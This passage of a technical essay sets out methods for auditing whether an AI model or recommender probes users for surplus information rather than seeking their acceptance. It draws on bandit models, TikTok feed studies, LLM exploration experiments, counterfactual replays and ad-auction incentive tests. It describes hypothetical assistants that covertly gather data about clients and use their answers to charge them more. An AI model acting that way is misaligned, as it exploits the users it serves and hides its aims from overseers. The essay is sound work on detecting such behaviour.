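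Such moments arise when the system has something else to ask about. For example, a fourth plan might have a neutral layout and a flat roof. Half the clients like flat roofs and accept this plan with probability 0.9, while the other half accept it with probability 0.1. Clients' taste in roofs is independent of their taste in layouts. Before the client has seen the plan, its predicted acceptance is 0.5 and its information gain is 0.53 bits.

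| Client's answers so far | Probability of preferring open layouts | Plan with the highest predicted acceptance | Information gain from another open or closed plan | Information gain from the flat-roofed plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | Standard (0.6) | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Accepted an open plan | 0.9 | Open (0.82) | 0.21 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Accepted two open plans | 0.99 | Open (0.89) | 0.03 bits | 0.53 bits |
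| Accepted one open plan, refused another | 0.5 | Standard (0.6) | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |

An acceptance seeker keeps offering open plans as long as the client accepts them. An information seeker switches to the roof after one acceptance, because the client's taste in layouts is no longer the biggest unknown. When the client's answers conflict, the acceptance seeker falls back on the standard plan, which offends nobody, while the information seeker asks about either the layout or the roof.

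Rechecking doubtful results helps anyone trying to learn. In Ham and Qiu's simulations, a simple adaptive survey was up to 15 percentage points more likely to detect a real effect than one that sampled all options evenly. They suggest this was partly because the adaptive survey collected more data on options that had looked good by luck, which corrected the false impression. If a log shows a system returning to surprising answers even when it has safer options, that is consistent with trying to learn.

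To use a whole log, the auditor multiplies the ratios for all the menus:

likelihood ratio = Π [ P(menu | information rule, earlier answers) ÷ P(menu | acceptance rule, earlier answers) ]

The auditor gives both rules the same candidates and history, and updates the beliefs about the client after every response. Both rules therefore adapt, so ordinary adaptivity has little effect on the ratio. The ratio measures only how much better one explanation fits than the other, and it can favour information seeking even when both fit badly. A long-run acceptance rule might also ask about the roof, since a client who likes open layouts and flat roofs will be easy to please later. The auditor should calculate the ratio against that rule too.

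An auditor who doesn't know the rule might try to infer the system's estimates from its choices. Petriconi and colleagues do this for a class of randomised rules in which a formula links the probability of each choice to the learner's estimate of its average payout. If the system also chooses options to gain information, the method could wrongly attribute those choices to high payout estimates. For example, if an assistant often showed closed plans to learn about its clients, the inferred estimates would wrongly imply that the assistant predicted clients would like them. Comparing the inferred estimates with the acceptance rates in the log could reveal the error.

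### What "explore" meant in the TikTok study

In a 2024 study, Vombatkere and colleagues sorted TikTok videos into "exploit" and "explore". They drew on 347 donated viewing histories, which covered 9.2 million views of 4.9 million videos, and analysed the 220 users who had seen at least 1,000 videos.

For comparison, five bots each went through 1,000 videos on new accounts. One skipped every video, one watched every video to the end, and one chose at random between skipping and watching. The other two also liked half of the videos and followed half of the creators, again at random. For a second comparison, the researchers shuffled the real feeds by swapping the videos at each position between users.

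A video counted as *exploit* if it met at least one of these conditions:

- It had the same creator as any of the previous 50 videos.
- It shared a hashtag or a creator with one of those 50 that the user had liked or watched to the end.
- It shared a hashtag with any earlier video that the user had saved as a favourite, or whose creator the user followed.

Everything else counted as *explore*. The researchers removed catch-all hashtags such as #fyp and grouped similar ones. They started with a longer list of conditions and kept the ones that picked out many more videos in the real feeds than in the shuffled ones.

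| Feed | Average share labelled exploit |
|---|---|
| Real users | 50% or slightly more |
| Bots | 31% |
| Shuffled feeds | 20% |

The researchers estimated that 30% to 50% of the videos exploited known interests. If 20% of unconnected videos match by chance, an observed share of 50% implies that 37.5% were really connected, which falls within that range. In a later replication, Mosnar and colleagues found that about 36% of videos matched the interests they had given their bots.

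The estimate has some weaknesses as a measure of adaptivity. The first condition doesn't involve a response, so a run of videos by one popular creator would count as exploiting the user's interests even if the user had skipped every one. The shuffle also exchanged videos between all users, not just comparable ones. If some users watched in different languages, the shuffle would break up hashtags that went together because of language, and the 20% allowance would be too low. People who like more videos also create more opportunities for a match. The quarter of users with the highest exploit shares liked 14% of their videos, compared with 3% in the lowest quarter, but the labelling rule would produce some of that difference.

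The explore label doesn't isolate probing because it covers every video left over from the other labels. It groups any attempts to learn about the viewer with popular videos, new videos that don't yet have an audience, and videos with no useful hashtags. The researchers had no record of why TikTok chose any video, so they couldn't check whether the labels were correct.

They did calculate how personal each label was, by placing each video at the same point in other users' feeds and counting how often the label changed. It changed in 83% of feeds on average for exploit videos and in 8% for explore videos. The researchers infer from the low figure that explore videos are probably not personalised, but a video chosen to test a new guess about one viewer would also score low. If TikTok showed a beekeeping video to someone who had never watched one, to see how they reacted, the video would be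 unrelated to that person's history and to most other people's, so its label would rarely change.

An auditor could divide up the remainder by swapping histories, only between comparable viewers, to test whether the topics of explore videos depend on the viewer's earlier answers. A viewer's own history and a swapped one should predict popular videos and videos with missing hashtags equally well. Any remaining dependence would show that some of the explore videos were personal. Those personal videos could still be ordinary guesses about what the viewer would enjoy, so the auditor would then have to compare how well the acceptance and information rules predicted them.

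## How much acceptance the system gives up for information

The likelihood ratio compares two rules that the auditor wrote down in advance, but an assistant that seeks both acceptance and information may follow neither. The auditor can instead estimate how much weight the assistant gives to each goal. If it often passes over plans that clients would probably accept in favor of plans that reveal more about them, the auditor can calculate how much acceptance it gives up for each bit of information. Market researchers use the same kind of calculation to estimate how much more people will pay for a laptop bag with a handle.

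### Separating directed exploration from noise

An assistant may show a less popular plan because the plan is informative or because its choices are erratic. Psychologists have the same problem with people, since someone who tries an unfamiliar restaurant may be curious about it or may not care much where they eat. Gershman (2017), in *Deconstructing the human algorithms for exploration*, showed that uncertainty affects the two kinds of exploration differently. Tomov, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies*, set out the resulting model for a choice between two options:

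P(option 1) = Φ(*w*₁ × V + *w*₂ × RU + *w*₃ × V ÷ TU)

The function Φ turns a score into a probability, so a score of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 84% and −1 gives 16%. Uncertainty about an option here means the standard deviation of the chooser's belief about that option's average reward.

| Term | In the psychology experiments | For a system choosing menus |
|---|---|---|
| V, value difference | Expected reward of option 1 minus that of option 2 | Difference in predicted acceptance |
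| RU, relative uncertainty | Uncertainty about option 1 minus uncertainty about option 2 | Difference in information gain |
| V ÷ TU, value difference over total uncertainty | V divided by the combined uncertainty about both options | Difference in predicted acceptance, which counts for less when the system knows little |

A positive *w*₂ means directed exploration, which tilts choices towards the more uncertain option even when both look equally good. The third term captures random exploration. It shrinks when total uncertainty is high, moving choices towards 50–50 regardless of which option is more uncertain. If the first two weights are 0 and the third is 1, the formula is exactly Thompson sampling with bell-curve beliefs.

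Tomov and colleagues tested the model on 31 people who chose between pairs of options labelled "safe" or "risky". Safe options paid the same amount every time, while risky options paid amounts that varied around a fixed average. When one option was safe and the other risky, participants tended to favour the risky one even when the expected values were equal, as directed exploration predicts. When both were risky, the difference in value affected their choices less than when both were safe, as random exploration predicts, though this effect was weak (*p* = 0.07). The fitted weights were 0.166 on value and 0.175 on relative uncertainty, so participants would give up roughly one point of expected reward for one extra point of uncertainty.

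The floor plans fit this design. For a new client, the standard plan is safe because its acceptance rate is 0.6 for both types. The open plan is risky because its rate is 0.9 for one type and 0.1 for the other, which gives a standard deviation of 0.4. But an untested plan that either 90% or 10% of all clients will accept also has a standard deviation of 0.4, and showing it would be item exploration rather than probing. An auditor looking for probing should therefore measure information gain about the user and include uncertainty about the plan as a separate term.

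### The price of one bit

A simpler version of the model uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of showing one plan divided by the probability of showing the other. Suppose an auditor fits this rule to the log:

log-odds = 10 × (difference in predicted acceptance) + 2 × (difference in bits)

The open plan is 0.1 less acceptable to a new client than the standard plan and 0.53 bits more informative. When the assistant chooses between the two, the log-odds of showing the open plan are −1 + 1.06 = 0.06, so it shows that plan about 52% of the time. If the assistant gave no weight to information, the log-odds would be −1 and it would show the open plan 27% of the time.

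Dividing the second weight by the first gives the exchange rate, 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2. The assistant gives up to 0.2 of acceptance probability for one bit. This rate estimates *λ* in the baseline formula if the auditor has accounted for later acceptances. At this rate, the 0.53 bits from the open plan are worth about 0.106 of acceptance probability, slightly more than the 0.1 the assistant gives up to get them.

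How often the assistant shows one plan isn't enough to estimate the rate at which it gives up acceptance for information. If it showed the open plan 40% of the time, an auditor who assumed a weight of 10 on acceptance would infer that it gave up acceptance for information. But a noisier assistant, with a weight of 4 on acceptance and none on information, would also show the open plan 40% of the time. The auditor can measure the noise by observing how the assistant chooses between equally uninformative plans. If two standard plans have acceptance rates of 0.7 and 0.6, an assistant with a weight of 10 shows the first plan 73% of the time, compared with 60% for an assistant with a weight of 4.

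The auditor also needs to see what happens when the system must give up more acceptance to get information. A catalogue may contain several standard plans, some more popular than others, and the open plan will sometimes be an alternative to each. The table gives the open plan's share of these choices under three rules.

| Acceptance rate of the standard plan | Acceptance only | Acceptance and information | Thompson sampling |
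|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 74% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 27% | 52% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 12% | 28% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 5% | 13% | 50% |

Thompson sampling shows the open plan half the time in every row of the table, however much acceptance is lost per bit of information. When the standard plan's rate is 0.6, the rule that gives up acceptance for information shows the open plan almost the same share of the time. An auditor who looked only at that row would calculate that Thompson sampling gives up about 0.19 in acceptance per bit, even though it has no term for information. The other rows distinguish the two rules, because an assistant that trades acceptance for information seeks less information as the acceptance lost per bit rises.

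Errors in predicted acceptance also distort the rate. If the assistant predicted that new clients would accept the open plan with probability 0.55, its predicted loss of acceptance was only 0.05, and the estimated rate falls from 0.2 to about 0.11 per bit. The auditor should therefore use the assistant's predictions from the time, after checking them against what clients actually accepted.

Even an accurate estimate of how much acceptance the system gives up per bit doesn't establish what the information was for. In the two-round example, the open plan's 0.53 bits added 0.22 of an acceptance in the second round, or about 0.41 per bit. An assistant that gave the second round a little under half the weight of the first would therefore give up 0.2 of an acceptance per bit just to win later acceptances. The estimate is evidence of surplus information gathering only to the extent that it exceeds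 what the information would add in later acceptances.

A moderate number of menus can give a fairly precise estimate. If the auditor already knows the weight on acceptance, 400 choices between the standard and open plans would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.16 to 0.24 for the acceptance the system gives up per bit. The interval would be wider if the auditor were uncertain about that weight.

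### Language models and people playing slot machines

In *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) fitted models of this kind to the choices of people, language models and standard bandit algorithms. They used two tasks from psychology. In the first, the player chose between two slot machines for ten rounds, and each machine's average payout stayed fixed. The second had four machines and 300 rounds, and the average payouts drifted. The human data came from earlier experiments, with 45 people in the first task and 31 in the second. The language models received a text record of their past choices and rewards and were told to maximise their total reward.

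The main model gave each machine a score:

score = *β* × (estimated payout + *φ* × uncertainty + *ρ* if the player chose it last time)

The probability of choosing a machine was proportional to the exponential of its score. A low *β* means noisy choices, and *ρ* measures the habit of repeating the last choice. The exchange rate *φ* is the number of points of expected payout the player would give up for one more point of uncertainty.

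| Player | *φ*, two machines with fixed averages | *φ*, four machines with drifting averages |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.08 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o-mini, answering directly | −0.26 | −7.98 |
| GPT-4o-mini, invited to think out loud | 0.11 | −10.46 |
| DeepSeek-V3, answering directly | −0.22 | −4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3, invited to think out loud | 2.55 | −3.46 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash, thinking off | 0.36 | −4.19 |
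| Gemini-2.5-flash, thinking on | 1.10 | −2.93 |
| o3-mini, low thinking | 1.20 | −6.56 |
| o3-mini, high thinking | 2.56 | −4.19 |
| Upper-confidence-bound algorithm | 1.40 | −9.98 |
| Thompson sampling | −1.84 | −13.18 |
| Epsilon-greedy | −5.63 | −7.77 |

In the two-machine task, thinking before answering raised *φ* for every language model, in some cases above the human level. Zhang and colleagues conclude that thinking makes models explore more deliberately and more like people. They interpret the negative figures in the four-machine task as a failure to direct exploration effectively.

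The bandit algorithms give reason to doubt that second interpretation. An upper-confidence-bound rule adds a bonus for uncertainty by design, yet in the four-machine task its estimated *φ* is −9.98, as if it strongly avoided uncertainty. This is probably because the fitted model and the algorithm measure uncertainty differently. The fitted model treats payouts as drifting, so a machine's uncertainty grows the longer the player leaves it alone. The algorithm treats payouts as fixed, so its uncertainty depends mostly on how often it has played each machine. A language model with a negative *φ* might also have been seeking uncertainty, but by a different measure from the fitted model's.

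Epsilon-greedy has the opposite problem. It ignores uncertainty, so its *φ* should be zero. Zhang and colleagues varied its rate of random choices in a two-machine task with 300 rounds. The estimate was −4.5 when 10% of choices were random and 27 when 90% were. At the higher rate, *β* was only 0.012, so the algorithm hardly responded to payouts. Calculating an exchange rate means dividing by the weight on payouts, so the result can be very large when that weight is close to zero. An auditor should report both weights as well as their ratio.

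The estimate of *φ* also depends on the other terms in the model. In the four-machine task, *φ* for people was 0.88 when the model allowed for repeated choices and 0.16 when it did not. If someone tends to stay with the same machine and the model has no term for that habit, some of the repetition looks like a dislike of uncertainty. Many assistants have similar habits, such as keeping to one style of floor plan during a session, so the auditor's model needs a term for them.

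A negative *φ* did not always mean poor play, either. When prompted to think out loud, Gemini-2.0-flash had a *φ* of −2.8 in the four-machine task, but it scored an average of 1,504 points below the best possible total, compared with 1,509 for people.

Comparing how well choice models predict with and without the uncertainty terms is a partial check on whether those terms matter. For o3-mini with high thinking, the choice model with only payouts and noise gave the actual choices in the two-machine task a typical probability of 0.70. Gershman's model, which includes uncertainty, raised this to 0.84. For GPT-4o-mini without thinking, the probability stayed at 0.68, so the data give little reason to think that GPT-4o-mini responds to uncertainty.

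All of these language models are now old. In early 2026, Zhang and colleagues ran a longer version of the two-machine task with several of the same models and the newer DeepSeek-V3.2, and thinking again increased directed exploration. In a separate test, changing the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, made no systematic difference. Unlike a system in an audit, the language models in both tasks were choosing for themselves and learning about machines, so the results don't show whether a model would choose options to learn about a user.

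### Working backwards from choices to beliefs

The rate at which the system gives up acceptance for information depends on the acceptance it predicted when it chose each menu. If the company didn't log these predictions, or if the auditor doesn't trust the logs, the auditor may be able to infer the predictions from the menus the system chose.

*Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) calls this the *inverse bandit* problem. An observer sees which slot machines a learner plays but not what they pay, and tries to estimate their average payouts. If the learner has already found the best machine, the observer can tell only that the others are worse. While the learner is still learning, the observer can also get some idea of how much worse a machine is from when the learner stops playing it.

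Guo and colleagues prove a limit on how accurate any such estimate can be. For payouts between 0 and 1, and a learner that is expected to play an inferior machine *n* times,

average error ≥ (1 ÷ 16) × (1 ÷ √*n*)

More exactly, each set of payouts within a broad range can be paired with another so that no method can beat this limit on both. The limit applies even to an observer who sees the payouts, so it also applies to an auditor whose log includes clients' responses, unless other data reveal more about the option. With 100 plays, the limit is about 0.006, which is too small to matter much in an audit. Efficient learners pose a harder problem because they quickly stop playing inferior machines. Under standard rules, *n* grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from a thousand rounds to a million only doubles *n* and lowers the limit by 29%.

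Some learners reveal even less. Guo and colleagues give the example of a rule that plays at random for a fixed period and then commits to the machine with the best average. Its random plays don't depend on the payouts, so its choices reveal which machine had the best average but not by how much. If an assistant gave every new client the same opening questionnaire, the auditor couldn't infer the assistant's beliefs about the client from the questions.

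*Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2022) extends the problem to choices that depend on circumstances. Its main example is allocating livers for transplant, where doctors' views about which features of patients and organs matter have changed over the years. The method infers these views from the cases and the decisions, without data on how the decision-makers judged the results. One version assumes that the decision-maker updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, and the other assumes only that behaviour changes smoothly.

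An auditor could use this approach to trace how an assistant's estimate of a client's tastes changed from menu to menu. But the model assumes that the decision-maker chooses each action with roughly the probability it assigns to that action being best, as in Thompson sampling. The model has no separate term for wanting information, so an auditor could mistake an option offered to probe the client for one the assistant expected the client to accept.

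Petriconi and colleagues make a similar assumption but work backwards from the choices one round at a time. In their reference rules, the probability of choosing an option depends on how far its estimated value is above or below a common threshold, divided by the learner's uncertainty about that value. For example, an assistant might show plan A with probability 0.69 and plan B with probability 0.31. In one version of the rule, these probabilities mean that A's estimated value is 0.5 standard deviations above the threshold and B's is 0.5 below. If the assistant's uncertainty is 0.1 for A and 0.2 for B, its estimated value for A is higher by 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15.

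The method works only while the assistant is still exploring. The same calculation gives a gap of 0.70 if the assistant shows A with probability 0.99, and 0.93 if the probability is 0.999. The auditor would need hundreds of comparable menus to tell those two probabilities apart. Near 0.69, an error of the same size would change the gap by less than 0.01. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only rounds in which both the chosen option and the most frequently chosen one are reasonably likely. In simulations with eight options and a minimum probability of 0.4 for each of the two, very few rounds qualified.

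Estimating the probabilities also takes a lot of data. In one set of simulations, the learner kept its rule unchanged for batches of 500 to 2,000 choices while the observer counted how often each option appeared. A floor-plan client won't look at 500 menus before the assistant updates its rule, so in practice the auditor needs the logged selection probabilities.

### When the auditor's measure of uncertainty is wrong

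In the example with plans A and B, an auditor who assumed twice as much uncertainty about both would infer a gap of 0.30 instead of 0.15. Petriconi and colleagues tested milder versions of this mistake by giving the observer the wrong starting uncertainty about one option. The errors were largest early on and usually shrank as the learner gathered data. This is a problem for an auditor because the early rounds are also when a system has most to learn about a new user.

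The same problem affects estimates of how much people seek information. *Revisiting the Role of Uncertainty-Driven Exploration in a (Perceived) Non-Stationary World* (Guo and Yu, 2021) reanalysed the choices of 21 people who each played 128 short games with three options. Players usually learn most about the options they like, which makes it hard to separate the effect of value on their choices from the effect of uncertainty. The experiment followed the design of the Horizon Task and reduced this difficulty by dictating the first few choices. In half of the games, participants had to try one option four times, another twice and the third not at all before choosing freely.

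Guo and Yu analysed these choices with three models of how people learn. In the best-fitting model, participants believed the payouts could change during a game, even though the experimenters had told them otherwise. The estimated bonus for uncertainty was much larger under this model than under the other two, and uncertainty accounted for more than half of the first free choices. An auditor who uses the wrong learning model can mistake deliberate exploration for noise.

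The error can also make an auditor overestimate how much acceptance the assistant gives up per bit. Suppose a client has accepted two open plans. An auditor who assumes that tastes are fixed calculates that showing a third would yield 0.03 bits. If the assistant's model includes a 10% chance that the client's taste changes between rounds, its estimate is 0.24 bits. Suppose another plan is slightly more popular, so showing the third open plan gives up 0.05 of acceptance. That is about 0.2 per bit by the assistant's estimate but about 1.7 by the auditor's, and the auditor might conclude that the assistant gives up an unusual amount of acceptance for information.

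The best protection is to obtain the system's own measure of uncertainty. If the system doesn't have one, or the company won't release it, the auditor should fit several learning models and compare how well they predict held-out menus. Reporting the acceptance given up under each model that predicts well would show how much the estimate depends on the choice of model. Guo and Yu also simulated choices from their fitted models and checked that the fitting procedure recovered the weights they had put in, as did Zhang and colleagues. An auditor should do the same and include simulated systems that don't follow the fitted model, since those caused the largest errors in the slot-machine study.

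*Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) shows that fitting many common learning models is a non-convex problem, so a search can settle on weights that are better than any nearby but not the best overall. Guo and Yu started each search from 20 random points to reduce this risk. Zhu and colleagues instead solve a simpler convex problem. In their tests, this approach performed about as well as existing methods and took much less time. Their basic models have no term for uncertainty, so an auditor would have to add one.

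### Information or novelty

Options a system knows little about are often ones it has rarely shown, so a preference for novelty can look like a preference for information. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (2025) compared four explanations of how people explore. Seeking novelty best explained most participants' behaviour, and seeking information gain came second.

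Some plans can separate the two motives. Suppose a new kind of plan is unfamiliar to a client, and half the clients of each type would accept it. Its predicted acceptance is the same as the open plan's, but the client's response reveals nothing about their taste in layouts. If the assistant shows this plan as often as an equally unfamiliar open plan, novelty is the better explanation. If the assistant shows the open plan much more often, novelty can't account for the difference.

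Without such cases, the auditor has to include both novelty and information gain in the model and estimate a separate weight for each. This takes far more data when the two are strongly correlated. At a correlation of 0.9, the auditor needs about five times as many menus to estimate the weight on information gain as precisely as if the two were uncorrelated.

Uncertainty may guide exploration more than expected information gain does. In *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* (2026), people chose which of two tables to learn about, and the difference in uncertainty between the tables predicted their choices better than the difference in expected information gain did. A system could likewise favour options it is uncertain about without calculating what it would learn from a response. An auditor who tested only for information gain might underestimate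 how strongly uncertainty affects the system's menus, so it is worth fitting the model with each measure.

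## Experiments that change the horizon, the answers or the user

A log covers only the situations that arose, and the system's own choices helped create them. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration* (Zajkowski, Kossut and Wilson, 2017) describes this problem in studies of people playing slot machines. Because players mostly choose machines that pay well, the machine they know least about usually also looks worst, and an observer can't tell whether a player who tries it wanted information or chose carelessly. Floor-plan logs have the same problem. If an assistant has shown a client six open plans and the client accepted them all, it has little evidence of how the client would react to a different design, and it also predicts that a different design would do worse.

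An auditor who can intervene doesn't have to wait for a revealing case. They can put the system in two situations that differ in one respect, such as whether the client will ever come back, and compare the menus it presents. The auditor needs either a copy of the system, run with the developer's permission, or accounts on the live service.

### Changing how long information stays useful

*Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma* (Wilson, Geana and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment called the Horizon Task, in which a player chooses between two slot machines with different average payouts. The experimenter dictates the first four plays. In some games the player tries one machine once and the other three times, so playing the less-tried machine again would give more information. In other games the player tries each machine twice. The player then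 gets either one free choice or six.

The main analysis uses only the first free choice. Up to that point, the games differ only in whether the player has one choice or six, and only a player with six can use what the first one reveals. If players pick the less-tried machine more often when they have six choices, they are exploring in a directed way. If, in the games with equal information, they pick the worse machine more often when they have six choices, they are exploring at random.

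Sadeghiyeh, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration*, measured both effects in 82 young adults.

| First free choice | One choice left | Six choices left |
|---|---|---|
| Less-tried machine, unequal information | 51.5% | 54.9% |
| Machine with the lower average, equal information | 28.8% | 35.5% |

Only the increase in the second row was statistically significant. Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, pooled data from 1,392 people and found both effects clearly. The standard choice model predicted 81% of choices when people had one choice left but 73% when they had six, and neural networks trained on the pooled data did no better. An auditor should therefore expect some systems to choose more noisily, as well as seek more information, when the horizon is longer, and should estimate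 the noise separately for each horizon.

To adapt the task, the auditor tells the floor-plan assistant that a new client will either see one plan and never return, or see two. The table gives the share of clients who would get the open plan when the only alternative is the standard one. The calculation uses the same noise as the earlier one of acceptance lost per bit, and counts a second round as much as the first. The assistant in the surplus-information row also gives up 0.2 of acceptance per bit.

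| Rule | Client seen once | Client seen twice |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance now | 27% | 27% |
| Long-run acceptance | 27% | 77% |
| Surplus information | 52% | 91% |
| Thompson sampling | 50% | 50% |

The first column separates long-run acceptance from surplus information, which a passive log often can't do. Among 100 clients seen once, an assistant pursuing only acceptance would show the open plan to about 27, and rarely to more than 36. A low-noise system is harder to detect. If it always shows the plan with the highest score, it will show the open plan to a one-time client only if it gives up at least 0.19 of acceptance per bit of information. The auditor can lower that threshold to 0.04 by offering a standard plan with an acceptance rate of 0.52 instead of 0.6.

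The prediction depends on two assumptions. One is that the system uses the horizon it is told. Thompson sampling ignores it, so the open plan's share stays at 50%. A trained system may also keep up a habit that worked in training, when nearly every client came back. If the open plan's share is equally high at both horizons, the system probably ignores the horizon. When the assistant is built on a language model, the auditor can state the horizon in its instructions. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) and *CogBench* (2024) have already tested such models on the Horizon Task, although the models were playing for their own rewards.

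The other assumption is that a user's answer doesn't help the system serve anyone else. At Facebook Watch, responses to exploratory videos improved a model that served all users, so even a viewer who never returned could have raised later acceptance among others. The auditor can run an isolated copy of the system and, after each client, erase what it learned, but a system trained to gather data for everyone may keep doing so in the copy.

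Even when both assumptions hold, a high share in the first column may reflect optimism about unfamiliar options rather than a search for information. Using their model, Zajkowski and colleagues could hardly distinguish a player who wanted information from one who expected unfamiliar machines to pay well. Psychologists get around this by measuring the change between horizons, since optimism affects both. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* makes the same point about people who simply like or dislike ambiguity. An auditor looking for surplus information can't use this solution, because the evidence is in the one-round condition itself. The auditor therefore has to check that the assistant wasn't overestimating how many clients would accept the open plan before drawing conclusions from the 52%.

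Luo and colleagues' results suggest that the last round of a longer session is a poor substitute for a session with a one-time client, even though using it would save effort. In games with six free choices, people became more predictable as the end approached, but even their last choice was less predictable than the choice of someone who had only one. By the last round, the system has also learned most about the options it favours, which brings back the problem that the forced plays were meant to solve.

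### Reversing one answer

The auditor can also load a client's history into two copies of the system, reverse the latest answer in one, and compare what each copy shows next. Everything else is identical, so any systematic difference comes from that answer. Outsiders can approximate this by copying accounts, as Kaplan and colleagues did on TikTok.

The choice of history matters. Suppose a client has accepted one flat-roofed plan and one open plan, and has just seen a second open plan. No plan in the catalogue is both open and flat-roofed.

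| Answer to the second open plan | Predicted acceptance, open / flat-roofed | Information gain, open / flat-roofed | Next plan if seeking acceptance | Next plan if seeking information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 0.89 / 0.82 | 0.03 / 0.21 bits | Open | Flat-roofed |
| Refused | 0.50 / 0.82 | 0.53 / 0.21 bits | Flat-roofed | Open or closed |

Reversing the client's answer moves the two kinds of assistant in opposite directions. After a refusal, the assistant seeking acceptance returns to the roof it knows the client likes, while the one seeking information returns to the layout, which is now in doubt. An assistant seeking long-run acceptance should offer the same menus as one seeking immediate acceptance, at least over the next two or three rounds, because the client is already easy to please and learning more would add little.

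An assistant that values both acceptance and information is harder to detect. If it gives up 0.5 of acceptance per bit of information, it shows the flat-roofed plan whichever answer it gets. At 0.2 per bit, with the same noise as before, it would choose the flat-roofed plan over the open one 42% of the time after an acceptance, compared with 33% for an assistant that ignores information. Detecting a difference of that size takes several hundred replays, which is practical on a copy of the system but not with live accounts.

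The reversed history also has to be believable. If the auditor changes only an early answer, the history will contain later menus that the system would never have shown after the new answer. Reversing only the latest answer avoids this. The history may also contain other traces of the original answer, such as a message in which the client praised the plan or the time they spent looking at it. A copy that receives a refusal along with the words "I love it" may give the refusal less weight, and the auditor would then underestimate how much the answer matters.

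### Withholding answers from the selection rule

In this experiment, clients respond as usual, but the rule that picks the menus never receives the responses of a random half of them. If the assistant has no information about this, its first menu can't change. The auditor can still measure how much using the answers increases later acceptances. In the two-round example, using the first answer should add 0.22 of an acceptance in the second round, more than the 0.10 that the open plan gives up to get it. If the auditor measured a benefit of only 0.05, later acceptances by the same client would not explain the open plan. Mahajan and colleagues made a similar comparison at Facebook Watch.

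Telling the assistant in advance lets it change the first menu, which makes this a different experiment. The predictions depend on exactly what the auditor takes away. Those below assume an assistant that always shows the plan with the highest score and expects two rounds of equal weight. The last column also assumes that it gives up more than 0.19 of acceptance per bit.

| What the assistant is told | Acceptance now | Long-run acceptance | Surplus information |
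|---|---|---|---|
| It will see the answer and choose the next plan | Standard | Open | Open |
| It will not see the answer | Standard | Standard | Standard |
| It will see the answer, but a fixed rule will choose the next plan | Standard | Standard | Open |

The assistant has no reason to show the open plan if the answer is completely hidden from it. The experiment in the second row can therefore confirm that the assistant chose the plan for its information, but not why it wanted that information. In the third row, the answer is still informative but can't improve any later menu, so only an assistant that seeks surplus information would keep asking.

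The assistant can still learn a client's taste when the auditor withholds their answers, because a client who refuses a plan may close the session or type a request for separate rooms. Some systems also record a missing response as a refusal, in which case the auditor has changed the answers instead of withholding them. Clients who keep seeing plans they have already turned down may become irritable and refuse more, which would exaggerate the value of the answers. Because some clients will get worse service, the experiment needs their consent or planted users.

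### How ad buyers test whether past bids count against them

Companies that buy advertising space online have a related worry. When someone opens a web page, an exchange may auction the space on it. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid what the space is worth to you. That stops being true if the seller uses today's bids to set tomorrow's *reserve price*, the minimum it will accept, because an honest bid then gives the seller information that will cost the buyer money later.

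Deng and Lahaie developed a test for this in *Testing Dynamic Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions* (2019), and Deng (2020), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design in Complex Environments*, sets it out in full. The buyer sorts the auctions into groups, for example by website and type of device. On one day it multiplies all its bids in each group by a random factor, say between 0.8 and 1.2. On the following days it bids honestly everywhere and calculates

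test score = average over groups of (factor − 1) × later profit

The factors average 1, so the score should be close to zero if past bids have no effect. A negative score means high bids led to worse results later, as with reserve prices. A positive score means low bids led to worse results later, which could happen if the exchange stopped inviting low bidders.

Deng tried the test on more than 20 million auction records from Google's ad exchange, simulating a seller that set reserve prices from one large advertiser's bids. Changing bids by up to 20% cost the advertiser about 3.5% of its profit per group on the day of the experiment, and was enough to detect the reserve prices in every auction format except the pure first-price auction, where winners pay their own bid. A bidder who bids its true value makes no profit in that format with or without a reserve price, so there was no difference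 in profit for the test to detect.

An auditor could borrow the design to find out what an assistant does with the answers it collects. Suppose 200 planted clients all end up asking for the same open plan. A random half accept the first open plan they see, and the others refuse one before accepting. If the clients who accepted immediately then get higher quotes for the same house, the assistant or its owner is using their answers to charge them more. The auditor has to measure something like price, which a client's taste shouldn't affect. If the auditor instead measured which plans the assistant showed later, every personalised system would fail.

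This tests how a company uses the information, and it might raise its quotes using answers it never set out to collect. The unit of the experiment also matters. *Testing Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions* (2018) reports that the results will be inconclusive unless the buyer's groups line up with the ones the seller uses to set reserve prices. If an assistant sets its quotes by neighbourhood, and each neighbourhood contains as many eager clients as reluctant ones, the differences cancel out and the auditor finds nothing. Munoz Medina, Lahaie and colleagues, in *Statistical Tests of Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions*, add that other business rules can limit how far a seller moves its reserve prices, which makes the effect harder to detect, as a cap on an assistant's quotes would.

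### Planted users and the TikTok replication

With a planted user, the auditor already knows what the system is trying to find out. Suppose a planted client prefers open layouts, has no preference about roofs, and comes back for 20 rounds. The catalogue again has no plan that is both open and flat-roofed. An assistant pursuing immediate acceptance would show the standard plan and might never discover the client's taste. One pursuing long-run acceptance would try an open or closed plan early and then settle on open ones. An assistant seeking surplus information would start testing roofs once the client's layout preference was clear, and then whatever else it didn't know, even though the client was already accepting open plans about as often as they would accept any plan.

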